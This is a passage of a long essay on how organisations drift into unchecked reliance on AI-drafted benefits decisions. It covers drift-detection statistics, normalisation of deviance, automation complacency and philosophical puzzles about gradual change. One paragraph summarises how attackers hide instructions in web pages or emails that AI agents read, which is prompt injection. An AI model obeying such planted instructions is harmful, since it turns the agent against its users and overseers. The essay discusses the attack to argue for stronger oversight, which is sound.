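The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* every month keeps small random excesses from piling up. People usually set *k* at half the size of the lasting change they want to catch. The office uses *h* = 20 and *k* = 2, which suits a lasting rise of 4 points. Because *S* can't go below zero, a run of unusually careful months doesn't hide a later rise.

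Without scatter, the reading in month 1 is 1 point above the baseline, which is less than the allowance, so the total stays at zero. In month 2 the excess equals the allowance, and the total is still zero. From month 3 the monthly additions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the total passes 20 in month 8.

| Month | Reading | Points above moving baseline (*w* = 0.25) | Points above fixed baseline | Cumulative sum *S* |
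|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 1.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 23% | 2.3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 24% | 2.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 25% | 3.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 26% | 3.3 | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 27% | 3.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 28% | 3.6 | 8 | **21 (alarm)** |
| 13 | 33% | 3.9 | **13 (alarm)** | 66 |
| 60 | 80% | 4.0 | 60 | 1,711 |

The five-month gap between the two alarms overstates the advantage of the cumulative sum, because real readings scatter and a single high one can cross the 12-point limit early. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the single-reading alarm first sounds a little after month 9 on average, and the cumulative sum alarm sounds a little before month 8. So here the cumulative sum warns the office about a month and a half earlier. Most of the improvement comes from using a fixed baseline, which is quick to do in a spreadsheet.

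The cumulative sum is more valuable when the change is small and then stops. Suppose the rate rises from 20 to 24 per cent and stays there, a shift of one standard deviation. According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, a cumulative sum with these settings takes an average of 10.4 monthly readings to catch a lasting shift of that size. A single-reading limit of 12 points would take about 44 months.

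### False alarms

People soon ignore an alarm that sounds too often. The usual way to compare methods is by their *average run length*, the average number of readings before an alarm, which should be long when nothing has changed.

SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* puts the average gap between false alarms at 370 readings for a single-reading limit of three standard deviations, and at 465 for a cumulative sum with the office's settings (half a standard deviation for *k* and five for *h*). Both figures count alarms for falls as well as rises. An office that takes monthly readings and watches only for rises would see half as many false alarms, or about one every 740 months (roughly 62 years) with the single-reading limit and one every 930 months (roughly 77 years) with the cumulative sum.

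These rates would suit a single office well. An agency that tracked 100 offices with the cumulative sum would get a false alarm from one of them about every nine months, which still seems manageable. It could lower *h* to catch drift sooner, but it would then have more false alarms to investigate.

The figures assume that the readings follow a bell curve, that random variation in one month is unrelated to variation in the next, and that the office knows its true baseline. The last two assumptions will often be wrong in real offices. If claims pile up every winter and staff check fewer drafts as a result, several high readings will occur close together and set off the alarm without any lasting change.

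An error in the baseline can do more damage. If the office sets its baseline by averaging four monthly readings, the baseline has a standard error of 2 points, as large as the allowance *k*. If the baseline is 2 points too low, readings will exceed it by an extra 2 points on average. This cancels the allowance, and false alarms occur about every three years instead of every 77.

Averaging a whole year would reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points. But if the drift has already begun, the average for months 0 to 11 would be around 25.5 per cent, and the baseline would include more than five points of drift. It would be better to examine many more drafts in the first month or two, which reduces the scatter without giving the rate time to change.

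Even a true alarm shows only that the rate has risen. Whether 28 per cent is too high depends on the limit the office sets and on whether the drafts are good enough to justify the extra trust.

### Showing people the change

Someone still has to look at the result and care about it, and the way the office presents its figures may affect whether they do. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, published by Liu, Snell and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, reports experiments that suggest this. The researchers told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some participants saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

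People who saw the yes-or-no graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, while those who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. They even perceived a larger change in temperature than the people who had seen the temperatures. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph didn't close the gap in perceived impact, so failing to spot the slope can't fully explain it. The difference also appeared in a smaller experiment with real lake and temperature records.

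A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests that the yes-or-no graph got people's attention partly by giving them a false impression. When asked whether the data contained a point of marked change, 73 per cent of those who saw the freezing record said yes, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. There was no such point, because the researchers had generated both kinds of data with a constant rate of change.

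The benefits office could do something similar by reporting each month whether more than half of all drafts went through unchecked. The answer would be no almost every month until about month 22, then mixed, then yes almost every month after month 38. That shift would be hard to overlook, but it would also suggest that something happened in the middle of the third year, and the manager might waste time looking for a new hire or software update that caused it. The rate would also double over nearly two years before the report showed any change.

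Neither graph is enough alone, so the office could print the monthly readings with a line at the original 20 per cent and put the yes-or-no row underneath. It is unclear whether this would make a manager act, because Liu and colleagues asked people how large an impact they saw and did not test whether they did anything about it.

### Missing records and improving AI

A fixed baseline requires an early measurement, which many organisations won't have. Few people measure how often they check a new tool's output in its first week, when they are busy learning to use it. Pauly met the same difficulty in studying fisheries. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he complains that many fisheries scientists dismiss information about the past as anecdotal, although anyone trying to counter the loss of memory has to rely on it.

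The office may be able to reconstruct its starting point. Access logs, if they still exist, could show whether caseworkers opened the claimant's file before approving the first few hundred drafts. An old training manual might show what managers expected of staff, though not what staff did. Former employees can help too, but their memories may be unreliable. The developers in METR's trial misjudged how AI had affected work they had just finished, and the former employees would be describing habits from years ago.

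If no earlier record survives, the office has to start from today's 56 per cent. It can then detect further drift, but it cannot measure the 36 points that came before. It should at least label the figure as the first measurement, or in a few years somebody will take it for the original level.

An old baseline creates a different problem when the AI improves. The original 20 per cent reflects what people did with a worse tool, so there is no particular reason to treat it as the right level for a better one.

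So the office will sometimes need a new baseline, but changing it routinely is dangerous. If the software resets the baseline to the latest reading every January, each year's rise reaches 12 points in December and exceeds the single-reading limit only by chance. The office then has a moving baseline again, one that moves once a year. A cumulative sum that restarts each January would still raise an alarm in the eighth month of every year, five times in all, each time after a rise of about 8 points.

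It would be better to change the baseline only when someone has evidence that the drafts have improved, and to have that person record the evidence, the date and the old figure. The 20 per cent figure should stay on the chart. Otherwise whoever receives the fifth alarm will see only a rise from 68 to 76 per cent and may not think it worth a meeting.

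## Has the added trust been earned?

By month 36, staff in the benefits office approve more than half of the drafts without checking them. When the manager asks why, they say the drafts are good and nobody has had trouble with them for months. They may be right, but a lack of trouble is a good reason to check less only if bad drafts would have caused trouble that somebody noticed.

### What sixty quiet cases show

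Suppose a caseworker checks 60 drafts thoroughly and finds no errors. If 5 per cent of drafts were wrong, the chance of 60 correct ones in a row would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

Such a clean run would be unlikely, so she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. (A quick way to find this limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean checks.)

Her colleague approves 60 drafts without opening a file and hears of no problems. Some errors do surface by themselves. A claimant whom the office wrongly refused may appeal, although one it overpaid has little reason to write in. Suppose one error in five comes to light. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, only 1 per cent will cause trouble that anyone hears about, and the chance of 60 quiet cases is:

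0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

He would have a quiet run more often than not, even though about three of his 60 decisions would be wrong.

| Sixty cases with no known error | All checked | None checked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this if 5% of drafts are wrong | 4.6% | 55% |
| Error rates it rules out with 95% confidence | above 4.9% | above 24% |
| Probability that the drafts are good, if it was 50% before | 92% | 62% |

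The last row assumes that the manager began by thinking it equally likely that 1 per cent or 5 per cent of drafts were wrong. The quiet run should make her slightly more optimistic, so unchecked success is weak evidence. The colleague would need about 300 quiet cases to learn as much as the caseworker learned from 60 checks. If only one error in twenty surfaced, he would need about 1,200. He can't tell which figure applies, because nobody can count the errors that never surface.

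### How less checking makes the drafts look better

The problem grows as the office checks fewer drafts. Suppose it handles 1,000 drafts a month, 5 per cent are wrong every month, and checking a draft catches any error in it.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Month 0 | Month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts checked | 800 | 200 |
| Errors found by checking | 40 | 10 |
| Errors that surface later in unchecked drafts | 2 | 8 |
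| **Errors the office knows about** | **42** | **18** |
| Errors nobody discovers | 8 | 32 |

The drafts are as bad as they were at the start, but the number of known errors has fallen by more than half. A manager who watches that number will conclude that the drafts have improved and that her staff were right to check them less. If she lets them check even less, the number will fall again.

She can avoid this mistake by dividing the errors found by the number of drafts checked. That gives 40 in 800 at the start and 10 in 200 at the end, which is 5 per cent both times. If the rate among checked drafts had fallen to 1 per cent, staff would have had a good reason to check less.

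This works only if the checked drafts are a fair sample. Caseworkers will probably find a higher error rate in drafts that look odd than in the rest, and a lower one in short, simple claims. The office should therefore pick some drafts at random. It may also need to check more than 60, because showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 checks with no errors.

### The O-rings

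An organisation can also check carefully and still talk itself into accepting what it finds. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, which is more worrying than the carelessness about rules that popular summaries tend to suggest. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025), for example, describes a culture in which firm rules come to seem like suggestions.

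The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them. Their tests and calculations suggested that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint. There was also a second ring behind it. The engineers judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again.

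This decision changed what counted as normal. When later flights came back with similar erosion, engineers could compare it with damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. In 1985 some of the damage was worse, with gas getting past a first ring and eroding the second. NASA and its contractor analysed that too and kept flying. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis that had allowed the flight.

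The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the cold might keep the boosters' O-rings from sealing. They could not prove the danger to NASA's satisfaction, and their own managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

It was the twenty-fifth shuttle flight. By the same arithmetic as in the benefits office, 24 flights without losing a shuttle rule out only a risk of disaster above about 12 per cent per flight. That record was poor evidence of safety, much weaker than the evidence of danger from the eroded rings.

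NASA's engineers recovered the boosters and examined the joints, so more checking would not have been enough to save Challenger. The benefits office's audits could fail in the same way if the auditors found errors in 3 per cent of drafts, decided that this was normal for such software, and then judged the following year's 5 per cent by how close it was to 3.

Vaughan's idea needs to be applied with some caution, because people usually turn to it after a disaster. Organisations also relax rules that were stricter than necessary, and do so without harm. While it is happening, this can look much the same as the normalisation of deviance. Telling them apart requires asking whether new evidence about the risk justified the change, or whether people had simply got used to it.

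In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI on his blog, Embrace The Red. His post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, describes a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. His main concern is attackers, who can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read (prompt injection). Agents usually work well, so companies become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, quotes Rehberger's conclusion that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

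Rehberger is right about this, and the arithmetic above is too optimistic for such cases because it relies on errors occurring at a steady rate, whereas attackers choose when to attack. An agent may have a perfect record only because nobody has yet found it worth attacking.

The comparison with Challenger is also weaker because NASA had a written design, and the eroded O-rings plainly departed from it. Many organisations began using AI agents without deciding how much checking to require, so they may have no standard that would let anyone notice a departure.

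### People who could have checked

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked volunteers to fly a simple simulator while monitoring an automated system. Volunteers whose system had been consistently reliable missed far more of its failures than those whose system's reliability had varied. People did much better when monitoring was their only task. Researchers call this kind of poor monitoring *automation complacency*, and a caseworker with a long queue works under the kind of conditions that produce it.

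Recent experiments with a chatbot suggest that people don't need a long record of success before they stop checking. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

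In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

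| Puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often people deferred to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, so some participants may have reached them on their own and then found that the chatbot agreed. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm, since it means that wrong advice led people to get about 14 fewer puzzles right in every hundred.

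They also may not have been foolish to follow the chatbot, since nobody had told them it would be wrong half the time. People with access to it still averaged about 51 per cent, slightly better than those who worked alone. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and may even be the best policy when the system is statistically better than the person.

People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, and people without it at 65 per cent. Chatbot users who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. If caseworkers are like these participants, the manager can learn very little from their confidence in the drafts about whether the drafts are right.

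The pattern persisted under time pressure in the second study, where some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Among those who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71 per cent when the chatbot was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong. When people under the same time limit had to solve a single puzzle without the chatbot, 33 per cent got it right.

The third study is the most useful for an employer. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, while other participants rejected 20 per cent, and they followed right advice slightly more often as well. So people can get better at telling right advice from wrong, at least when they have a reason to care and find out quickly how they did. Because the study combined the money with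 the feedback, we can't tell which mattered more. Most caseworkers get neither a bonus for correct decisions nor same-day feedback on the drafts they approve.

Even these participants followed more than half of the wrong advice. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 46 per cent of puzzles right, compared with 64 per cent for people who had the same incentives but no chatbot.

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Steven Shaw calls the experiments a clean demonstration rather than a complete map of how people use AI. He also believes people often slip into cognitive surrender without realising it. The confidence results fit that view, but each experiment covered only seven puzzles, so none could show how people's checking changes over months of use.

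### Why deference stops feeling like a choice

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers an explanation of how people can stop considering whether to check something. Nguyen describes a kind of trust that goes beyond relying on a thing and expecting it to work, to an attitude of not questioning that it will. A person with this attitude is disposed both to accept what the thing delivers straight away and to brush aside doubts about doing so.

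Nguyen's best example is a climbing rope. A beginner halfway up a wall already depends on her rope for her life, and may have read that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but she still worries about it. In one training method, climbers repeatedly jump off a little above their last anchor point until falling bores them. They had good evidence about the rope before they started, but the practice removes the worry so they can focus entirely on the climb.

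People may notice this kind of trust only when they lose it. After another driver swerved across a road and hit him head-on, Nguyen could no longer take other drivers for granted. His opinion of the average driver hadn't changed, and he still had to rely on other drivers as much as before. He hadn't realised until then how much he had trusted them.

On this account, a caseworker who has approved two thousand drafts skips the checks without considering whether to do them. If her manager asks when she decided to defer to the system, she may be unable to say.

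The account also helps explain why people who say they distrust AI often act on its output. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how unreliable memory is and admits that her own is unreliable too. She still acts on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is, and in that sense she trusts it. Similarly, a developer could say in a survey that AI makes too many mistakes and then accept the next forty lines of code it writes.

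Nguyen does not object to unquestioning trust, since nobody has time to question everything. But this trust saves effort by removing checks, which also makes it dangerous. Ordinary doubts no longer prompt a second look, so a caseworker who had excellent reasons to start trusting the drafts may be slow to notice when those reasons no longer hold.

Software makes this worse. The climber can at least inspect her rope before she climbs, but a supplier can change software without the user knowing. Nguyen makes this last point about Google Search, and it applies at least as well to a drafting system whose supplier replaces the underlying model.

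A person can be somewhere between trust and distrust, like a hiker on a rough path who doesn't test every step but looks down when it gets bumpy. With AI drafts, this attitude works only if bad drafts look different from good ones, but AI systems can produce mistakes that read as smoothly as everything else.

Nguyen supports his account with examples and argument rather than experiments, and says he is more confident that the attitude exists than he is about the details. The account seems right about ropes and roads. It would take research to find out whether caseworkers come to feel the same way about their software.

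### The case for relying more

There is a strong argument that growing reliance on AI is not always a failure of vigilance, and that refusing to rely on it more can be the greater mistake.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes the many things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He might be able to check any one of them, but not all. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. On his view, a patient who doubts a diagnosis should ask another doctor instead of reading up on the problem and diagnosing herself.

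Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose data alone took perhaps 50 person-years to collect. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in it had been calculated, and none of them could have done the experiment by themselves. If knowledge required each person to have all the evidence, nobody would know what the paper had found.

Hardwig wrote about human experts, but his reasoning applies to any source that is better than the person consulting it. AI systems have improved greatly, and they now do some of the checking better than people do. For instance, Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. A caseworker who overrules a system that is right more often than she is may be putting her pride ahead of the claimant's interests.

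The invented audit of 200 claims described earlier shows how this can happen. At the first audit, 150 of the drafts were right. Caseworkers who weighed each draft against their own judgement got 167 claims right, so accepting every draft would have led to 17 fewer correct decisions. In the version where the drafts improved, 180 were right, but the caseworkers' final decisions were right on only 173 claims. Accepting every draft would then have led to seven more correct decisions and saved everybody time.

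An office that went on checking as before would therefore be making a mistake, and claimants would be worse off. Anyone who criticises growing reliance has to take this harm into account. It is harder to see than the harm from a bad draft, because overruling a correct draft looks like diligence.

But Hardwig's argument requires the layperson to have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Those reasons can pass through several people, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the benefits office, the caseworker may rely on the manager's choice of software, the manager on the supplier's tests, and the supplier on the office to report errors. If they all assume that someone else has checked how good the drafts are for this office's claims, none of them has the evidence.

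Hardwig also accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such doubts matter more for laypeople than for other experts, who can test the argument and will discover a colleague's bias. A company selling drafting software has a stake in how good people think the drafts are. Its test results may be sound, but the office would be wise to look for results from someone else.

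So the disagreement is mostly about evidence. If random checks show that the drafts are better than the caseworkers' own work, Hardwig's argument supports relying more on the drafts, even though no caseworker can explain how the system works. Without those checks or equally good evidence, his argument doesn't yet apply.

### What casual use misses

Even someone who checks may learn less from a few good answers than they think. Suppose the drafting system gets a certain type of claim right 97 per cent of the time, with errors falling at random. A caseworker who tries one such claim will very probably see a good draft, but the chance of five good drafts in a row is only 86 per cent. One good draft therefore can't show her that the system consistently gets that type of claim right.

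Errors may also cluster. If they all occur in claims from self-employed people, she could check dozens of claims from employees without finding an error.

Choosing the model with the best overall score doesn't guarantee that the added trust has been earned either, because the best performer may not be the most reliable. *SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores reliability separately from performance, ranked the two most reliable of 18 models only sixth and eighth for performance.

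Good evidence can also go out of date, because a new version of the software may make mistakes that the old one didn't. The benefits office should therefore check a new random sample whenever the supplier changes the software. If the new version gets 5 per cent of drafts wrong, thorough checks of 60 drafts have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

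## Where to draw a line when no single step matters

Suppose random checks show that the drafts are better than they were at the start, but still not good enough to approve without checking. Staff should then check less than they did in the first month and more than they do after five years. The manager wants to set a limit somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent. Whatever number she proposes, up to 80, a colleague can reply that raising it by one point would do no detectable harm.

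### The argument from the heap

The colleague's reply has the form of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains don't make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The benefits office has its own version:

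1. An unchecked acceptance rate of 20 per cent is acceptable.
2. If a given rate is acceptable, then a rate one percentage point higher is acceptable too.
3. Therefore, after sixty uses of the second premise, 80 per cent is acceptable.

The argument works just as well in reverse. If 80 per cent is unacceptable, and one point less never makes the difference, then 79 per cent is unacceptable, and so on down to zero, where staff check every draft. The colleague who says that one more point won't matter and the critic who says that any unchecked draft is the start of a disaster rely on much the same premise. That premise can't support either of them, because it implies both that every rate is acceptable and that none is.

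Nearly all philosophers who work on the paradox think the argument is flawed, and most think the flaw is in the second premise. They disagree about why that premise seems true, and their answers have different consequences for someone who has to choose a number.

### Three accounts of the missing boundary

On the *epistemic* theory, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. There is a highest acceptable rate, perhaps 41 per cent, and 42 per cent is too high. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but nobody can know the whole pattern of use or how it fixes the boundary. Even the theory's supporters grant that it sounds implausible.

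It does give the manager some useful advice, because Williamson also argues that knowledge of this kind needs a margin for error. She can know that a rate is acceptable only if the rates right next to it are acceptable too. So to know that her limit is acceptable, she has to set it a little below the highest acceptable rate.

*Supervaluationists* think that our use of the word "acceptable" leaves its boundary open, so there are many equally legitimate ways to make it precise. Suppose that every sensible way puts the limit somewhere from 35 to 50 per cent. Then 30 per cent is acceptable on all of them, 60 per cent on none, and 42 per cent on only some. Each has a highest acceptable rate, so the second premise is false on all of them, but no single number is the highest acceptable rate on every one.

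On this view, the manager chooses a limit within the range rather than discovering the correct one. Nobody can show that 40 should have been 41, so she can pick 40 because staff will remember it. But a limit of 60 would clearly be a mistake, because it is outside the range.

Delia Graff Fara defended a version of the epistemic theory in which the sharp boundary moves with the speaker's interests, so it is never where the speaker is looking. When the manager compares 43 per cent with 44, the two are so alike for her purposes that she treats them the same way, and the boundary can't fall between them. The same is true when she compares 44 with 45 next month. This describes well how a manager can review the figure every month and never find a reason to stop.

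If Graff Fara was right, the manager should choose her limit early, while she is comparing rates that are far apart, and write down the purposes she chose it for. A backlog of unpaid claims might later be a good reason to accept a higher rate, or it might just be ordinary pressure. Her successor will find it easier to tell which if he can read the original purposes.

Under all three accounts, a round number near the low end of the disputed range, chosen in advance, is a sensible limit. The manager therefore doesn't have to settle a debate that has lasted over two thousand years.

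### Where people switch their verdict

Experiments can show where people change their answer along such a series, and whether that point depends on which end they start from. If people keep their first verdict for too long, a form of hysteresis, a manager who starts at 20 per cent and moves up would accept rates that she would have rejected if she had started at 80 and moved down. That would be a serious problem for any office that judges its reliance as it goes along.

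Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for this pattern in two studies. They asked people to categorise coloured squares, shown in order, from the borderline between green and blue or between yellow and orange. People gave up their first category early, which is the reverse of hysteresis and which the paper calls enhanced contrast. This happened when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no to one name. It did not happen when they matched colours, so the effect seems to come from how people apply words and not simply from how they see the squares.

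Other experiments have had different results. The philosopher Diana Raffman has reported both hysteresis and enhanced contrast in ordinary speakers' use of vague terms when only the order of the items varied.

If enhanced contrast carried over to offices, a manager climbing from 20 per cent would object sooner than one coming down from 80, which is the opposite of what people who worry about drift expect. I would not count on it, because calling a square green doesn't save anyone work, as relying on AI can, and a laboratory session is much shorter than five years. But the experiments do show that the order of the cases can affect the verdict, so a manager shouldn't trust a limit she reached from only one direction.

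She could ask a dozen colleagues to judge written descriptions of the office at various rates, half of them in rising order and half in falling order. They would probably switch between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" at different points, and the spread between those points would be a rough estimate of the range in which it is unclear whether a rate is acceptable.

### The self-torturer

The heap argument is about whether a word applies, but the manager also has to act, and each further step saves her staff some time. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a case with this structure in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

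A man agrees to wear a portable medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0, which is off, to 1,000. The increments are so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try different settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to its previous position. He then either stays where he is or moves up one setting and receives $10,000. He can never turn the dial back down.

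Every week he seems to have a good reason to move up, since he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. If he always does, he will reach the top in a little over 19 years with $10 million, but in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. So he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Circular preferences like these are irrational under standard decision theory, but each of them looks reasonable.

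Portmore emphasises in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that Quinn assumes the man is fully informed and perfectly able to stop, so weakness of will is not the explanation. Portmore adds that such preferences are common. For every cigarette, a smoker may prefer quitting after it to quitting before it, and still prefer quitting now to never quitting.

Unlike the self-torturer, who cannot turn his dial back, the benefits office can go back to checking more, although that may be expensive. The self-torturer also knows from the start that he will get the same offer every week, while a manager at the office may see each proposal to check a little less as the only one.

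Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, show why this knowledge matters using the example of an amnesiac self-torturer. He forgets the earlier stages, believes with good reason that his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He ends up in the same agony as the original self-torturer, but he doesn't seem irrational. Successive managers who each stay for a year and approve one modest change are in a similar position, but they can't plead ignorance once a chart on the wall shows the rate since the first month.

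### Making a plan and keeping to it

Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though he will prefer one more step when he gets there. Quinn thought the man should change a reasonable plan only if he learns something he didn't anticipate when he made it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues for keeping to the plan because the man can foresee that he will regret abandoning it.

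The rule about new information helps the manager decide when to reconsider her limit. Suppose she sets it at 40 per cent when 3 per cent of drafts are wrong. If 3 per cent are still wrong when the office reaches 40, she has learned nothing new, and wanting one more point is not a reason to raise the limit. If only 1 per cent are wrong by then, she has new information and can reasonably reconsider.

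Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that a plan can do this much. Suppose someone plans to stop at setting 25, but changes her mind when she gets there and stops at 26, which she prefers. It is hard to say what she did wrong. The best answer is probably that her reason for moving to 26 is an equally good reason for moving to 27, so she has no grounds to be confident that she will stop at 26. But if she does stop there, moving to 26 has not harmed her.

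A larger gap in the reply is that many people never make a plan. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, imagines a man who assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad and ends up at 1,000. He had no plan to break, yet he has surely gone wrong. White proposes judging him by the plan or plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the beginning.

That suits the benefits office, where nobody planned anything. In month 36, with the rate at 56 per cent, the manager can ask what limit a sensible person would have set in month 0. Hindsight is a danger, since she has an obvious interest in answering 60 per cent. She could instead ask a manager from another office who doesn't know the current rate.

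### A failure with no moment of failure

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own reply begins with what they call *vague projects*, such as writing a book. A writer must spend many afternoons working, but she doesn't have to work on any particular one. She can read one more newspaper article on a Sunday and still finish the book, but she won't finish it if she reads one more every time she would prefer to.

They argue that a vague project requires a certain overall pattern of behaviour but only permits, and does not require, action at any single step. The writer must do enough work over the years. On a given Sunday she may put down the newspaper and work, even though that hour will almost certainly make no difference to whether the book gets written. A person can therefore act irrationally over a long period even if no single choice is irrational. The self-torturer, whose vague project is to live relatively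 free of pain, fails at it if he never stops, although there was no particular week in which he had to stop.

This account plausibly describes how drift looks in hindsight. A later inquiry could read the minutes of all sixty meetings in the benefits office and find no bad decision. The account also helps a manager who wants to stop, because she can refuse the next point without proving that it would cause harm.

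Tenenbaum and Raffman's account is much less helpful about when to stop. They contrast vague projects with buying milk on a walk home past seven grocery shops. Someone who has walked past six of them must go into the seventh. A vague project has no such last chance, so the manager could agree with their account and still let the rate rise next month.

### Is it only the heap again?

Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that the puzzle is a form of the heap argument and so doesn't require a new theory of rational choice. He begins with a version in which the man's preferences are precise. Each setting brings money worth 5 units and increases the pain by about a third. At first the money is worth more than the added pain, so the total rises until setting 10 and then falls. Under ordinary decision theory, he should stop at 10.

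Real preferences are vaguer than this, so the peak spreads into a zone. Below the zone the man should clearly go on, above it he has clearly gone too far, and inside it there is no clear answer. The claim that one more step is always worth taking is then false for the same reason as the claim that adding one grain never makes a heap. Elson advises picking any point inside the zone and stopping there.

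Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, disagrees, arguing that Quinn's puzzle differs from the heap argument. In the heap argument, the premise about single grains is a separate assumption that we can reject. In Quinn's story, the preference for one more step follows from his description of the case, above all from the fact that the man can't feel the difference. Elson partly agrees, conceding that if pain is bad only because of how it feels, and the next setting feels no different, it is hard to see how refusing $10,000 could be justified.

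The benefits office avoids this difficulty. When an unchecked error leaves a family without rent money, the family is worse off whether or not anybody at the monthly meeting can see it in the figures. The office's problem is less mysterious than the self-torturer's because somebody feels the harm from each additional point, even though the harm is too small for the manager to see easily in one month's figures.

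### If the whole is a loss, some steps are losses

In *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), Richard Chappell makes a simple objection to the whole puzzle. If a hundred equal increases in pain, taken together, are not worth the money that comes with them, then the average increase isn't worth its share either. If the first few were worth taking, some later ones must have been bad enough to outweigh those gains.

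The same reasoning covers any series of changes. Write *V*(*n*) for how good things are after *n* steps, counting everything that matters. Then:

*V*(60) − *V*(0) = [*V*(1) − *V*(0)] + [*V*(2) − *V*(1)] + … + [*V*(60) − *V*(59)]

The middle terms cancel. If the left side is negative, at least one of the sixty brackets must be negative, so at least one step made things worse. This holds however the harms interact, as long as each state has a definite value on a single scale.

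Tenenbaum and Raffman would reject that last condition. In their example, Barry has chronic back pain and is offered $100,000 to take one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It seems permissible for him to accept, however bad his pain already is. On Chappell's view, he should refuse at some level of pain, even if he will never get another offer. This is a real objection to the view, but it seems weaker than the objection to the alternative, which implies that a series of steps can leave a man much worse off even though no single step makes him worse off at all.

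Chappell also doubts that vague words describe what people care about. In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), he suggests that someone who wants a restful night's sleep wants sleep that is more restful rather than less, and doesn't care whether the word "restful" strictly applies. The manager could treat "acceptable" the same way, and ask how many wrong decisions each further point causes and how much time it saves.

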